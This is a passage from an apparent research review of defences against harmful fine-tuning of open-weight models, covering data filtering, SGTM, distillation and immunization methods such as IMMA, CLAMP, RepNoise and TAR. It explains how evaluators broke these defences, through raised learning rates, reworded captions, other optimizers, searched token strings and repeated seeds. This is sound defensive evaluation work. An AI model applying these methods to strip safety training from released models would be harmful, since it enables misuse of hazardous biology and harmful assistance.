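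The starting scores don't explain the difference. A model at 41 percent has less far to go than one at 20, but the model unlearned with ELM started at 20 percent and passed 60 percent in about 20 steps at the same rate. The filtered model took the longest, even though it had the highest starting score of all the defended models. This fits the view that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, while filtering leaves it out, so the attacker has to teach it to the model.

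Filtering therefore looks like the stronger defence in both studies, but developers should not claim that a filtered model can in general withstand 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. That figure applies to one learning rate and an attacker who has only papers. An attacker with well-chosen questions and answers may need far fewer steps. Writing such material takes expertise, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make. But once someone publishes a dataset, other attackers can use it for free.

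### Confining knowledge to weights the developer can delete

A filter depends on good labels. Making it stricter lets less dangerous text through but throws away more useful science. Shilov and colleagues try to reduce the damage from labelling mistakes with selective gradient masking (SGTM). The developer sets aside a small part of the network for the dangerous subject and treats three kinds of text differently during training.

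| Text | Set-aside weights while the model predicts | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | On | Only the set-aside ones |
| Labelled safe | Off | Only the others |
| Uncertain | On | All |

After training, the developer sets the set-aside weights to zero. The rest of the model has already learned to work without them.

SGTM is useful because it can remove much of what a model learns from dangerous text that nobody labelled. The set-aside weights already handle the subject, so training on such text mostly changes those weights, which are later deleted. The researchers tested this by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. When they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, ordinary filtering quickly became less effective, while SGTM declined more slowly. Leakage into the rest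 of the network also fell as they increased the model's size from 8 to 64 million weights. However, the SGTM model was somewhat worse at English than the model trained on filtered data.

In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than filtering, because it removed more biology for the same loss of other knowledge, including neighbouring subjects such as chemistry. It needed about 6 percent more computation to reach the same general ability. But it made relearning no slower than strict filtering did. Both models needed 92 million tokens to relearn the biology, while a model trained with only the biology articles removed needed 85 million.

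Distillation could help a developer who already has a trained model. The developer first makes that model unlearn the dangerous subject, then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate it. The new model learns only from the unlearned model's answers, so it should not pick up knowledge that the unlearned model keeps but never displays. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that unlearning followed by distillation survives fine-tuning much better than unlearning alone. According to O'Brien and colleagues, though, the tests covered only models of up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps. Distillation also takes much more computation than unlearning alone, because the new model has to relearn everything the developer wants to keep.

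### Making a subject harder to learn than it would be for a beginner

At best, filtering, SGTM and distillation leave the attacker with a model that doesn't know the subject but learns it at a normal pace. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the model learn more slowly than normal, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text, which repeatedly made the model worse at medicine while it learned everything else.

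The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. Token-level filtering hides individual medical words and phrases instead of dropping whole documents.

| Weights | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token-level filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
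| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20, and the advantage grew with model size. The model's general ability hardly declined, though its performance on biology questions fell somewhat more than with filtering alone. But every method eventually failed, and 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of the largest model's pretraining data.

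Plain filtering failed after 100,000 tokens here, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that it withstood 305 million. The measures are very different, so neither number shows how long filtering lasts in general. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, long before it can answer hard questions about medicine. The filtered text also probably contained a fair amount of everyday medicine.

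A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi shows the risk of judging a defence before anyone attacks it. Training software keeps a running record of recent gradients to steady its updates to the model. When suppression and ordinary training shared that record, the smallest model's loss on medical papers rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when each had its own. The first model looked much more ignorant, but the two took almost the same amount of fine-tuning to recover, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as with filtering alone.

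### Harms that filtering cannot address

Filtering suits hazardous biology because the facts are precise and come from a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works much less well for propensities, such as writing abuse or going along with harmful requests. They tested models with 1.7 billion weights that Maini and colleagues (2025) had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models were only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and were easier to corrupt with a prompt full of bad examples. Writing an insult takes no rare knowledge, so a filter has little to remove.

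Many serious harms depend on general skills. Writing a convincing phishing message takes the same abilities as writing a polite email from a bank. Even if a developer deleted every known scam from the training data, the model could still write a new one from a short description. To prevent that, the developer would have to make the model bad at writing persuasively to strangers.

Cyberattacks are a harder case because they need skill as well as specialized knowledge. Filtering out attack tutorials and collections of malicious code might slow down a weak model. But finding a flaw in a program is much like debugging it, so a model that is excellent at one will probably be good at the other. An attacker can also supply missing details in the prompt. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, for instance, started from published security fixes. Filtering the training data could not have kept those fixes from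 the attacker, and removing enough code to stop the model from understanding them would make it useless to programmers.

Even in biology, filtering may become less effective as models improve. Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models learn more from each example, so a small amount of dangerous text that gets past the filter could give them a dangerous ability. A very capable model might also infer some missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data. The public evidence comes from models too small to show whether either would happen. Several leading developers have said that they filter harmful content from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues reviewed those statements in 2025 and found no precise explanation of what the developers had removed or how they had checked that the filtering worked.

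## Does protection hold against attacks the defender did not foresee?

Filtering can't prevent phishing, abuse and other harms that need only general skills, so for those a developer still has to make the released weights hard to misuse. The attacker has the advantage of moving second, because the developer can't change the defence after release, while the attacker can still choose the training data, the settings and even the starting weights.

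The generalization condition covers only the first of these choices, the data. Li and colleagues tested all three in November 2026, mostly on image models. They found that existing defences overfit to the simulated attacker, meaning that the protection fits the particular attack the defender simulated more than the harmful task itself.

### Three defences that began with image models

A developer can fine-tune a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion to forget a living artist's style or a type of object, but further fine-tuning can undo this. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, took models that had each forgotten one type of object and trained them on pictures of it with LoRA. A classifier recognized the object in 1.3 percent of the models' pictures before this training and in 45.5 percent after three passes through the data.

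The IMMA defence uses the same two nested loops as MLAC, but its simulated attacker takes only one training step on pictures of the blocked subject. IMMA changes only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. With IMMA, the LoRA attack raised recognition of the blocked subject to only 2.2 percent. But recognition of nine other objects fell from 70.6 to 49.3 percent, so IMMA does poorly on stability.

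Zheng and Yeh also ran a limited test of whether protection against one fine-tuning method holds against another. They immunized a model against DreamBooth, which retrains the model's weights, and attacked it with Textual Inversion, which only adds a new word to the model's vocabulary. They then swapped the two methods. The protection held both times, though the evidence is sample pictures rather than measurements.

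IMMA protects against one subject at a time. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) showed that a model immunized against Van Gogh's style could still relearn Monet's and Picasso's. Zheng and Yeh's newer method, MIMA, simulates a separate attack for each subject, merges the attacked copies into one model, and makes that model do badly on all the subjects. The defender still has to list the subjects in advance.

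CLAMP deals with the length of the attack. Its designers, Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, argue that older methods simulate short attacks, while real users train for thousands of steps. CLAMP arranges the weights so that each harmful update is smaller than the one before. A simplified calculation shows why this could stop even a very long attack. If the first update moves the weights by a distance d, and each later update is at most q times as long as the previous one, with q below 1, the total movement can never exceed

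$$d+qd+q^2d+\dots=\frac{d}{1-q}$$

If q is 0.9, the weights can move at most ten times the length of the first update, however long the attacker trains. Sarker and colleagues report that CLAMP withstands long attacks on image generators, image classifiers and language models. But a learning rate ten times as high makes the first update ten times as long, which raises the limit tenfold even if q stays the same. The shrinking also happens only within a local region, and a large enough step could carry the model out of it.

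### The similarity gap ratio

Li and colleagues measure protection with a ratio from the IMMA paper, which calls it the similarity gap ratio. It is the percentage by which an attacker does worse with the immunized model than with the original. If it is negative, the attacker does better with the immunized model.

For artists' styles, the attacker's success is measured by how similar the fine-tuned model's pictures are to a set of reference pictures. On one automatic measure of similarity for Van Gogh, the original model scored 0.488 and the IMMA model scored 0.352, which is 27.9% lower. On two other measures, the IMMA model scored 21.4% and 3.6% lower. Li and colleagues report the average of the three reductions, 17.6%.

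These ratios are more useful for comparing attacks on the same defence than for judging how much protection an artist has. A ratio of 17.6 seems to mean that the attacker still gets over 80 percent of the style, but even unrelated pictures score well above zero on such measures, so the visible difference may be larger. In the IMMA paper's user study, all 30 participants judged the undefended model's pictures to be closer to the artists' styles.

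### Changing the data, the settings or the weights

The main experiment covered five artists. In the standard attack, which closely matches the one each defence was built for, the attacker trains a LoRA add-on using 20 pictures. Li and colleagues varied this attack by taking the pictures from a newer image generator, replacing captions that named the artist with descriptions of the style, or making small changes to the pixels, some random and some calculated from the immunized model's gradients. In other tests they kept the data the same and raised the learning rate, or rescaled some of the released weights without changing the model's output.

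The table shows the similarity gap ratio, averaged over the five artists.

| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Source of the pictures | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Captions | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Pixels, at random | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Pixels, using the model's gradients | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Source, captions and calculated pixel changes together | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Learning rate, three times as high | 6.8 | 20.6 |
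| Learning rate, ten times as high | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Scale of some weights | 8.1 | 9.6 |

Every change weakened both defences. For one artist, Kelly McKernan, IMMA's ratio fell from 23.6 to −1.5 when the attacker combined the three changes to the data. Changing the learning rate is more worrying, because it takes no skill and no new data. An ordinary user might choose a higher rate without knowing that the model had a defence.

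Raising the learning rate lowered the ratio mainly because the attacker got better pictures from the immunized models. The ratio could also fall if the original model got worse, but at the higher rates its similarity scores changed by no more than 0.024, while the immunized models' scores rose by 0.038 to 0.209.

The caption results suggest that much of the protection was attached to the protected artist's name. Li and colleagues found that immunization had amplified the model's response to that name by a factor of 58 to 111, and to other artists' names by a factor of only 11 to 15. An attacker who described the style without naming the artist therefore apparently avoided the strongest part of the protection.

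MIMA did even worse at a high learning rate. Over four groups of two or three artists, its average ratio was 20.8 under the standard attack, 8.2 with new captions and −5.3 at ten times the usual rate. The negative figure slightly exaggerates the failure, because the original model also did a little worse at that rate, and an attacker using the original would have kept the lower one. The safer conclusion is that the attacker did about as well with the immunized model as with the original.

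### Image classifiers

Li and colleagues also attacked Zheng and colleagues' condition-number defence, which slows an attacker who trains a linear layer on top of a frozen model. The attacker wanted the model to recognize car models, dishes, flowers, or a wider range of vehicles photographed by the public. The table gives the similarity gap ratio, based here on accuracy.

| Task | Standard attack | Different optimizer | Altered pixels | Defence built with synthetic images |
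|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 21.0 | 4.5 | −2.3 | 6.7 |
| Dishes | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 | not reported |
| Flowers | 5.6 | 0.9 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| Vehicles | 35.6 | 10.1 | 26.6 | 6.5 |

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The standard attack used a simple rule with one learning rate for every weight. The other optimizer, Adam, scales each weight's step separately, which partly compensates for the uneven curvature that the defence relies on. Adam is a common default for fine-tuning, so many attackers would use it without trying to defeat the defence. On all four tasks, the immunized model trained with Adam was more accurate than the original model trained with the simple rule. On the car-model task, the immunized model reached 30.4 percent and the original 28.3 percent.

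In the last column, the attack stayed the same but the defender had different data. A developer may not have real examples of the harmful task it wants to block, so Li and colleagues built the defence from images that another model generated from the category names. Most of the protection disappeared. This may be their most realistic test for dangerous subjects, where real data can be secret, illegal or too risky to collect.

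CLAMP also lost protection on these tasks. Its ratio for flowers fell from 20.6 to 6.9 at ten times the learning rate, and to 4.8 with altered pixels.

### What happens when the defender anticipates the change

A defender who knows about a weakness can add it to the simulated attack. Li and colleagues tried this by immunizing models with five different prompts per artist instead of one. Against captions that described the style, IMMA's average ratio was 8.8 with five prompts and 9.1 with one, so the extra prompts made no real difference.

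However, the defender's five varied prompts all contained the artist's name, while the attacker's captions left it out. The experiment doesn't show whether adding descriptions without names would have worked.

The learning-rate experiment is stronger evidence because the defender knew what the attacker would do. Li and colleagues built both defences with the attacker's learning rate, three times the usual one, but this didn't restore the protection. IMMA's average ratio was 6.0, compared with 6.8 when the defender used the usual rate, and CLAMP's was 14.7, compared with 20.6. Copying the new setting into the simulation may be too crude, since IMMA still simulates only one step of a much longer attack.

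The same approach did work for TAR, so a defender can sometimes repair a known weakness, but the repair is little evidence that the defence will withstand the next attack.

### Where some protection survived

CLAMP held up better than IMMA for some artists. For Kelly McKernan, CLAMP's ratio was 37.2 under the standard attack, 31.9 after all three changes to the data and 23.8 at ten times the learning rate. For Tyler Edlin, new captions lowered it only from 40.1 to 36.5. The condition-number defence also kept most of its protection on the vehicle task when the attacker altered the pixels.

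Combining changes didn't always help the attacker. For Tyler Edlin, new captions alone brought IMMA's ratio down to 9.0, while the combined attack on the data left it at 12.9.

These results matter less if the attacker can choose among the attacks. Tyler Edlin's ratio under CLAMP fell to 6.7 at the highest learning rate, though that result varied a lot between runs. If the attacker uses whichever tested change works best for each artist, the average ratio falls to about 2 for IMMA and 7 for CLAMP. The only ratio still above 10 is Kelly McKernan's under CLAMP, at 16.9. Picking the lowest of several noisy results makes the defences look slightly worse than they are, but a real attacker can also try several settings and keep the best model.

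### Do the results carry over to language models?

The image experiments used old and fairly small models, and an artist's style is a much narrower target than "harmful answers". A defender can capture Van Gogh's style with a few dozen pictures, but no dataset covers everything a criminal might ask, so there is little reason to expect defences to generalize better in language models.

Li and colleagues tested CLAMP on three language models with 1.5 to 2 billion weights. The attacker fine-tuned each immunized model on 238 harmful requests and answers. Under the standard attack, the models then gave harmful answers to at most 4.8 percent of 358 new requests. The figure rose to between 60 and 82 percent when the attacker added a short string of tokens to the training requests, using an automated search to find a string that would make the model more likely to comply.

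The comparison with the original models complicates this. The table shows harmful answers from Qwen2.5, as judged by one of two automatic graders. The original model's figure for the standard attack is estimated from the reported ratio.

| Attack | Original model | CLAMP | Similarity gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 6% | 1.2% | 79.6 |
| Best of 128,000 random strings | 25.2% | 14.3% | 43.6 |
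| String found by the search | 57.8% | 59.8% | −3.6 |

The ratio of 79.6 overstates CLAMP's strength because the standard attack barely worked even on the original model. CLAMP still gave some protection against the random string, but none against an attack strong enough to make the original model comply most of the time. This fits the image results, although the search needs more expertise than changing a learning rate.

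Other language model defences also weaken when the fine-tuning settings change. BECON resisted short attacks on Llama 2 better than RepNoise when Nguyen and colleagues used their standard learning rate. At five times that rate, RepNoise did better, and the model gave unsafe answers 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent with BECON. Each defence therefore has its own weak settings, which an attacker can find without knowing which defence the model has.

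Changing the weights without changing the model's answers also worked against language models in the earlier experiments on sharpening the curvature of a RepNoise model.

### Defending against one kind of harm and attacking with another

*Representation Noising* provides the clearest evidence on cross-domain generalization in language models. In their main experiments, Rosati and colleagues used the same examples to build the defence, RepNoise, and to attack it, which is the best case for the defender. They then built the defence with one half of a BeaverTails sample and attacked it with the other half. Harmfulness scores stayed at 0.12 or below, so the protection was not limited to the individual examples used to build it.

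The defence did much worse when the attack used a different kind of harm from the one it was built to resist. One version was built with BeaverTails questions and another with toxic text, and each was then attacked with both kinds of data. The table shows the harmfulness or toxicity score after attacks at three learning rates.

| Data for the defence | Data for the attack | 0.00003 | 0.00006 | 0.00008 |
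|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Toxic text | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Toxic text | Toxic text | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Harmful questions | Toxic text | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| No defence | Harmful questions | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Harmful questions | Harmful questions | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Toxic text | Harmful questions | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

The defence built with toxic text gave good protection against the weakest attack with harmful questions, but lost most of it at the highest learning rate. The defence built with harmful questions gave almost no protection against attacks with toxic text, and under the weakest of these it left the model more toxic than it would have been with no defence. Testing only the first defence against only the weakest attack would therefore have suggested that protection generalizes very well.

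Rosati and colleagues don't consider this a major limitation, because neural networks often do badly on data unlike their training data. That is a fair point about the method, but a developer who has to release a model still needs examples of every kind of harm that matters, because an attacker can exploit any kind left out.

HEx-PHI, the other collection of harmful questions that broke RepNoise, had an equally large effect. The RepNoise model had a harmfulness score of 0.06 after an attack with 100 BeaverTails questions and 0.74 after the same attack with 100 HEx-PHI questions. The HEx-PHI questions come from a different source, have a different format and include some new subjects, such as malware. Rosati and colleagues didn't test these differences separately, so it is unclear which of them defeated the defence.

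The gap was easy to close once it was known. Extending the defence with 230 other HEx-PHI questions reduced the attack's score to only 0.01. A developer could therefore gain a lot by building a defence from several independently written collections of harmful data instead of one large collection. The model would still be exposed to data unlike any of these collections, and the developer would have to find such gaps before publishing the weights.

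## How should a claim of resistance be tested?

Researchers usually look for gaps in a defence by attacking the defended model. If no attack succeeds, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched. Several defences did well in their designers' own tests but failed when other researchers changed small details of those tests.

### The guidelines in the immunization paper

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al.) recommends varying at least the learning rate and the amount of harmful training. The learning rates should run from one so low that the model learns nothing to one so high that training damages it. If the range stops while attacks are still getting stronger, the next rate up might have broken the defence. The attacks should also use as many examples, and as many passes through them, as possible. Measuring weak resistance requires training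 until the defence breaks, and the 75-step demonstration on Llama 2 was too short for that.

The defender and the simulated attacker should use separate data. Rosati and colleagues also suggest finding out how few examples a defence needs. Protecting a model against an attack with 10,000 examples by using 500 different ones is better evidence of generalization than using 10,000 to protect against 500. Collecting data for these tests is risky, since a dataset that is good for testing a defence is also good for attacking a model. To reduce this risk, they suggest using existing public data, keeping new data private, or replacing the harmful task with a harmless one. If the data is private, other researchers can't repeat the test.

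For stability, they recommend standard tests of ability, along with checks for bias and jailbreaks.

Finally, the designers of a defence should explain when it fails and try adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. For example, if a guarantee assumes that the attacker uses only gradients, the designers should try Newton's method, which also uses curvature. Rosati and colleagues later followed this advice when they attacked SpecDef with curvature-aware methods. But designers have little incentive to find an attack that ruins their results, so tests by other researchers are especially valuable.

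### Running the same attacks again

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues re-tested the published RepNoise model and the published TAR models for hazardous biology, mostly using attacks that the designers said their defences could withstand.

The smallest change in the retest was to shuffle the training examples and run each attack five times, using the designers' own code, data and settings. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2. The designers' published scores fell within the range of the new runs, so their result was real, but a single run could not show how much the results varied.

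The same thing happened with TAR. Its designers had reported that after two of the attacks the model scored no better than chance on the WMDP biology questions, and that a third raised its score to about 45 percent. When each attack was run five times, the best run of each passed 60 percent, close to the score of the original Llama 3 model.

The training software also affected the results. When Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' code with a widely used Hugging Face training program, attacks on both RepNoise and TAR succeeded more consistently, and those on RepNoise made the model as harmful as the undefended one. Two programs can run nominally the same attack but differ in details that papers often omit, such as which tokens count towards the loss.

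One of the original attacks on TAR worked in some runs and failed in others. Qi and colleagues changed only its learning rate schedule, and it then succeeded consistently. They chose this change because they saw in the training curves that the TAR model had extremely large gradients in the first few steps, which probably caused sudden changes in the weights and broke the model. Smaller early steps mostly avoided the problem. Designing this adaptive attack required only looking at graphs that most training software can draw. Its success suggests that much of TAR's protection came from unstable training, which an attacker can fix.

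Qi and colleagues raised the first published TAR model's WMDP score from about 25 percent to over 45 percent without any fine-tuning. The usual WMDP test gives the model a bare question and compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. They instead put the same questions into Llama 3's normal conversation format and had GPT-4o and human readers identify the answer in the full reply. TAR's designers then released a second version because they had found biology text in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. The second version's score did not jump when the format changed.

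Like circuit breaking, RepNoise and TAR hid some of the information they were supposed to remove. Qi and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning the models on data that did not contain that information. Training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions, and training on text that TAR was designed to leave alone largely restored the TAR model's biology score.

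### Side effects

The TAR paper reported a moderate loss of general knowledge. Qi and colleagues found much larger losses on other tests. In the first four rows of the table, higher scores are better. The last two rows give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered, so lower is better.

| Test | Undefended Llama 3 | First TAR version | Second TAR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
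| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and a model can pick the right letter even if it has trouble writing. The other ability tests require longer answers, and the TAR models often wrote nonsense. A paper that reported only MMLU would give the impression that TAR lowered the model's performance by about 10 points, when the model had almost completely lost the ability to solve school maths problems.

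The second version of TAR hid hazardous biology better than the first, but it also often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues asked 100 such questions and used an older language model, GPT-2, to measure the perplexity of the answers, which is higher when text is less natural. The average was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR version and 16.4 for the second.

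The last two rows show why stability has to include ordinary safety. Both TAR versions were more likely than the original model to answer harmful requests on other subjects. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR undid some of the model's earlier refusal training.

### Averages and worst cases

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* originally summarized TAR's resistance as an average over 28 attacks. According to Qi and colleagues, 20 of these used the same biology dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which the designers had already found could get past much of the protection.

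A simple example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose 26 attacks leave the model at 28 percent and two raise it to 60 percent. The average is

$$\frac{26\times 28+2\times 60}{28}\approx 30.3$$

which looks only slightly worse than guessing. But an attacker who knows about the two successful attacks will use one of them.

Qi and colleagues advise designers to state which changes to the model their defence should withstand, and then to test it against strong adaptive attacks within those limits. A claim limited to accidental damage can still be useful. Qi and colleagues also recommend repeating every attack with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run) and using several measures of safety and ability.

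### Training for longer

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) changed only the length of the attack, using a check that Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2019 for attacks on other machine learning systems. Under this check, if doubling the length of an attack makes it more successful, the original attack was too short to show that the defence works.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences, including Booster, CTRAP and SDD, to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total, and attacked the undefended models in the same way. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples, or 3,375 steps. They measured harmfulness and ability 21 times per run, more often near the beginning.

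All 72 defended models were more harmful after fine-tuning than before. Their StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.37 on average, but the smallest rise was only 0.02, so the count alone makes the defences look slightly worse than they were. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, only slightly below the undefended version's 0.528.

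VAA, a defence that trains refusals to survive small changes to the weights, did much better on one model, Zephyr, keeping its harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the protected Zephyr scored only 42.5 percent on general ability before any attack, compared with 66.4 percent for the undefended one.

Another VAA result shows why researchers should measure both harmfulness and ability during the attack. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of the Qwen3 model protected by VAA peaked at 0.36 and then fell to 0.24, while its ability dropped from 45.5 to 25.5 percent. Readers given only the final harmfulness score would not know about the peak, or that the later fall came with a loss of ability. The peak matters because an attacker can save copies of the model during training and keep the most useful one.

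The results from Zloczower and colleagues are good evidence that short tests overstate resistance. But because they ran each attack only once and did not vary the number of different examples, their results don't establish the smallest attack that would break each defence.

### TamperBench: searching for the attacker's best settings

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, automates the search for attack settings. It includes nine attacks, two of which represent harmless fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident. For each model and attack, it tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the most harmful result in which the model's loss of ability stays within a set limit.

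A simplified calculation shows how much a larger search helps. If a fraction q of all possible settings break a defence, and the tester picks n settings at random, the chance of finding at least one that works is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If 5 percent of attack settings work, five random attempts will find one 23 percent of the time, and 40 attempts will find one 87 percent of the time. Even 40 failures leave some doubt, because if about 7 percent of settings worked, 40 random attempts would still all fail one time in twenty. At 20 dollars per attempt, an attacker would spend about 280 dollars on average to break that defence. TamperBench's search should find a working setting sooner than random attempts would, because it uses earlier results to choose the next settings.

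The limit is the 10 percent loss on MMLU-Pro mentioned earlier, relative to the model's score before the attack. For example, it rules out the most harmful version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights after full fine-tuning, whose score fell from 59 percent to 18 percent. Under this limit, a defence also gets credit for making a model collapse under attack. The choice of 10 percent is a judgement, and harmfulness rose further when Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of 20 percent.

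Five of the 21 models had a published defence, and all five still scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack. The strongest attack usually trained the model to comply with a particular kind of jailbreak prompt. It averaged 0.84, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82, so a simple attack is often enough to defeat a defence.

TAR reduced the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because the TAR model left out the required answer letter 22 percent of the time. When a language model graded the full replies, its MMLU-Pro score rose to 0.24.

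This exposes a weakness in the limit on lost ability, which is set relative to the defended model's own score. An attacked TAR model could stay within the limit with an MMLU-Pro score of about 0.16, but an attacker might get much more use out of a different model that scores 0.45. Researchers should therefore also compare the attacked model with the undefended one. The ability test also had only 560 questions, so at a score of 0.18 the standard error is about 0.016, nearly as large as the permitted loss of 0.018.

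The choice of grader can also affect the result, so a modest improvement under only one grader is weak evidence that a defence works. The earlier finding that CRL made no difference against deliberate attacks used GPT-4o mini as the grader. With a smaller model trained for grading, CRL gave a modest improvement, with an average of 0.70 compared with 0.76 without it.

### Weaker attacks and better settings for the defence

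A designer could object that TamperBench tunes the attack but uses each defence with its published settings. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful examples. They then searched again for the best attack on each tuned defence.

The tuned defences did better against the weakened attack. Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. The base version of Llama 3 had the same score without Booster, but with it the score fell only to 0.41. The TAR version lowered the score of Llama 3 Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning usually reduced the damage to the models' abilities too. But under the full LoRA attack, every model scored at least 0.82, whether or not the defence had been tuned.

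These results show that a tuned defence may help a user whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, though the benefit depends heavily on the model. The defence gives very little protection against someone who trains mainly on harmful examples and can try many settings.

Most of the TamperBench models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. In smaller searches, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and Llama 3 with 70 billion reached 0.93, so larger models don't seem to be safer. The experiments also cover only defences that preserve refusals, so they don't show how well filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model.

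### Scoring the whole attack

A single measurement at the end of an attack can't distinguish a defence that failed at the start from one that held almost to the end. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose the tamper resistance integral, which combines safety and ability over the whole attack:

$$\text{TRI}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

S(t) is the model's safety after t steps, measured as the share of WMDP biology questions it gets wrong. C(t) is its average score on three tests of general ability, and T is the length of the attack. The published formula omits the division by T, but the reported scores are averages, so they must include it.

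Suppose two models start with a safety of 0.7 and an ability of 0.6, so the product is 0.42. Under attack, safety falls to 0.3 while ability stays the same, which lowers the product to 0.18. If this happens after 400 of 500 steps in one model and after 50 in the other, the scores are

$$\frac{400\times0.42+100\times0.18}{500}=0.372 \qquad \frac{50\times0.42+450\times0.18}{500}=0.204$$

although both models finish in the same state. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety and ability at each step before averaging, so a model can't score well by being safe at one time and capable at another.

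One study tested eleven models with four attacks of 500 steps each. An undefended Phi-3 model scored highest, at 0.358. A Llama 3 model with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. This difference of 0.005 means little, because halving the batch size changed the Llama 3.1 score by 0.022. The TAR model scored lowest, but the paper reports its score as 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text.

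TAR's average safety was 0.917, so the model answered only about 8 percent of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would get 25 percent right, so the model probably often failed to give a readable answer. The formula counts these failures as safety.

The integral has a more basic problem as a measure of protection against attackers. Suppose one attacked model answers 70 percent of the hazardous questions correctly and has an ability of 0.65. Another has collapsed and guesses on every test. Their products are nearly equal:

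$$0.30\times0.65=0.195 \qquad 0.75\times0.25\approx0.188$$

The attacker wants the first result, while a self-destructing defence is designed to produce the second. The integral counts lost ability as a failure of the defence, which makes sense for a model that ordinary users rely on but not for an attacker's private copy.

The integral also depends on starting knowledge as well as resistance, so a model that never knew much biology can score well without a defence. Measuring every 100 steps is too infrequent to assess weak defences, because undefended models have relearned hazardous biology in as few as 10 steps. The integral is a useful summary, but a paper should also show separate curves for safety and ability, alongside the undefended model's curves.

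### A checklist for the four conditions

The table lists what a paper should report before readers accept that its defence meets each condition. It combines the published guidelines with the problems found in later tests.

| Condition | What the paper must report | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | The harmfulness threshold φ, the kinds of attack covered and the attacker's full budget. The worst result across a wide range of learning rates, several random seeds, full fine-tuning and LoRA. At least one adaptive attack. Curves for harmfulness and ability until the defence breaks or the budget runs out, with the same attacks on the undefended model. | An average over attacks, one run per setting, or a final score alone |
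| Stability | Scores before any attack on tests that require written answers as well as on multiple-choice tests. Answers to harmless questions close to the blocked subject. Rates of compliance with other harmful requests and jailbreaks. | The loss on ordinary text, or one multiple-choice test |
| Generalization | Attacks with harmful data from an independent source, and with a kind of harm that the defence never used. A description of how the attacker's data differs from the defender's. | New examples from the same collection |
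| Trainability | The steps and settings needed to learn harmless tasks that the model does badly at first, compared with the original model. At least one task close to the blocked subject. Another test of resistance after the harmless training. | Good final scores on tasks unlike the harmful data |

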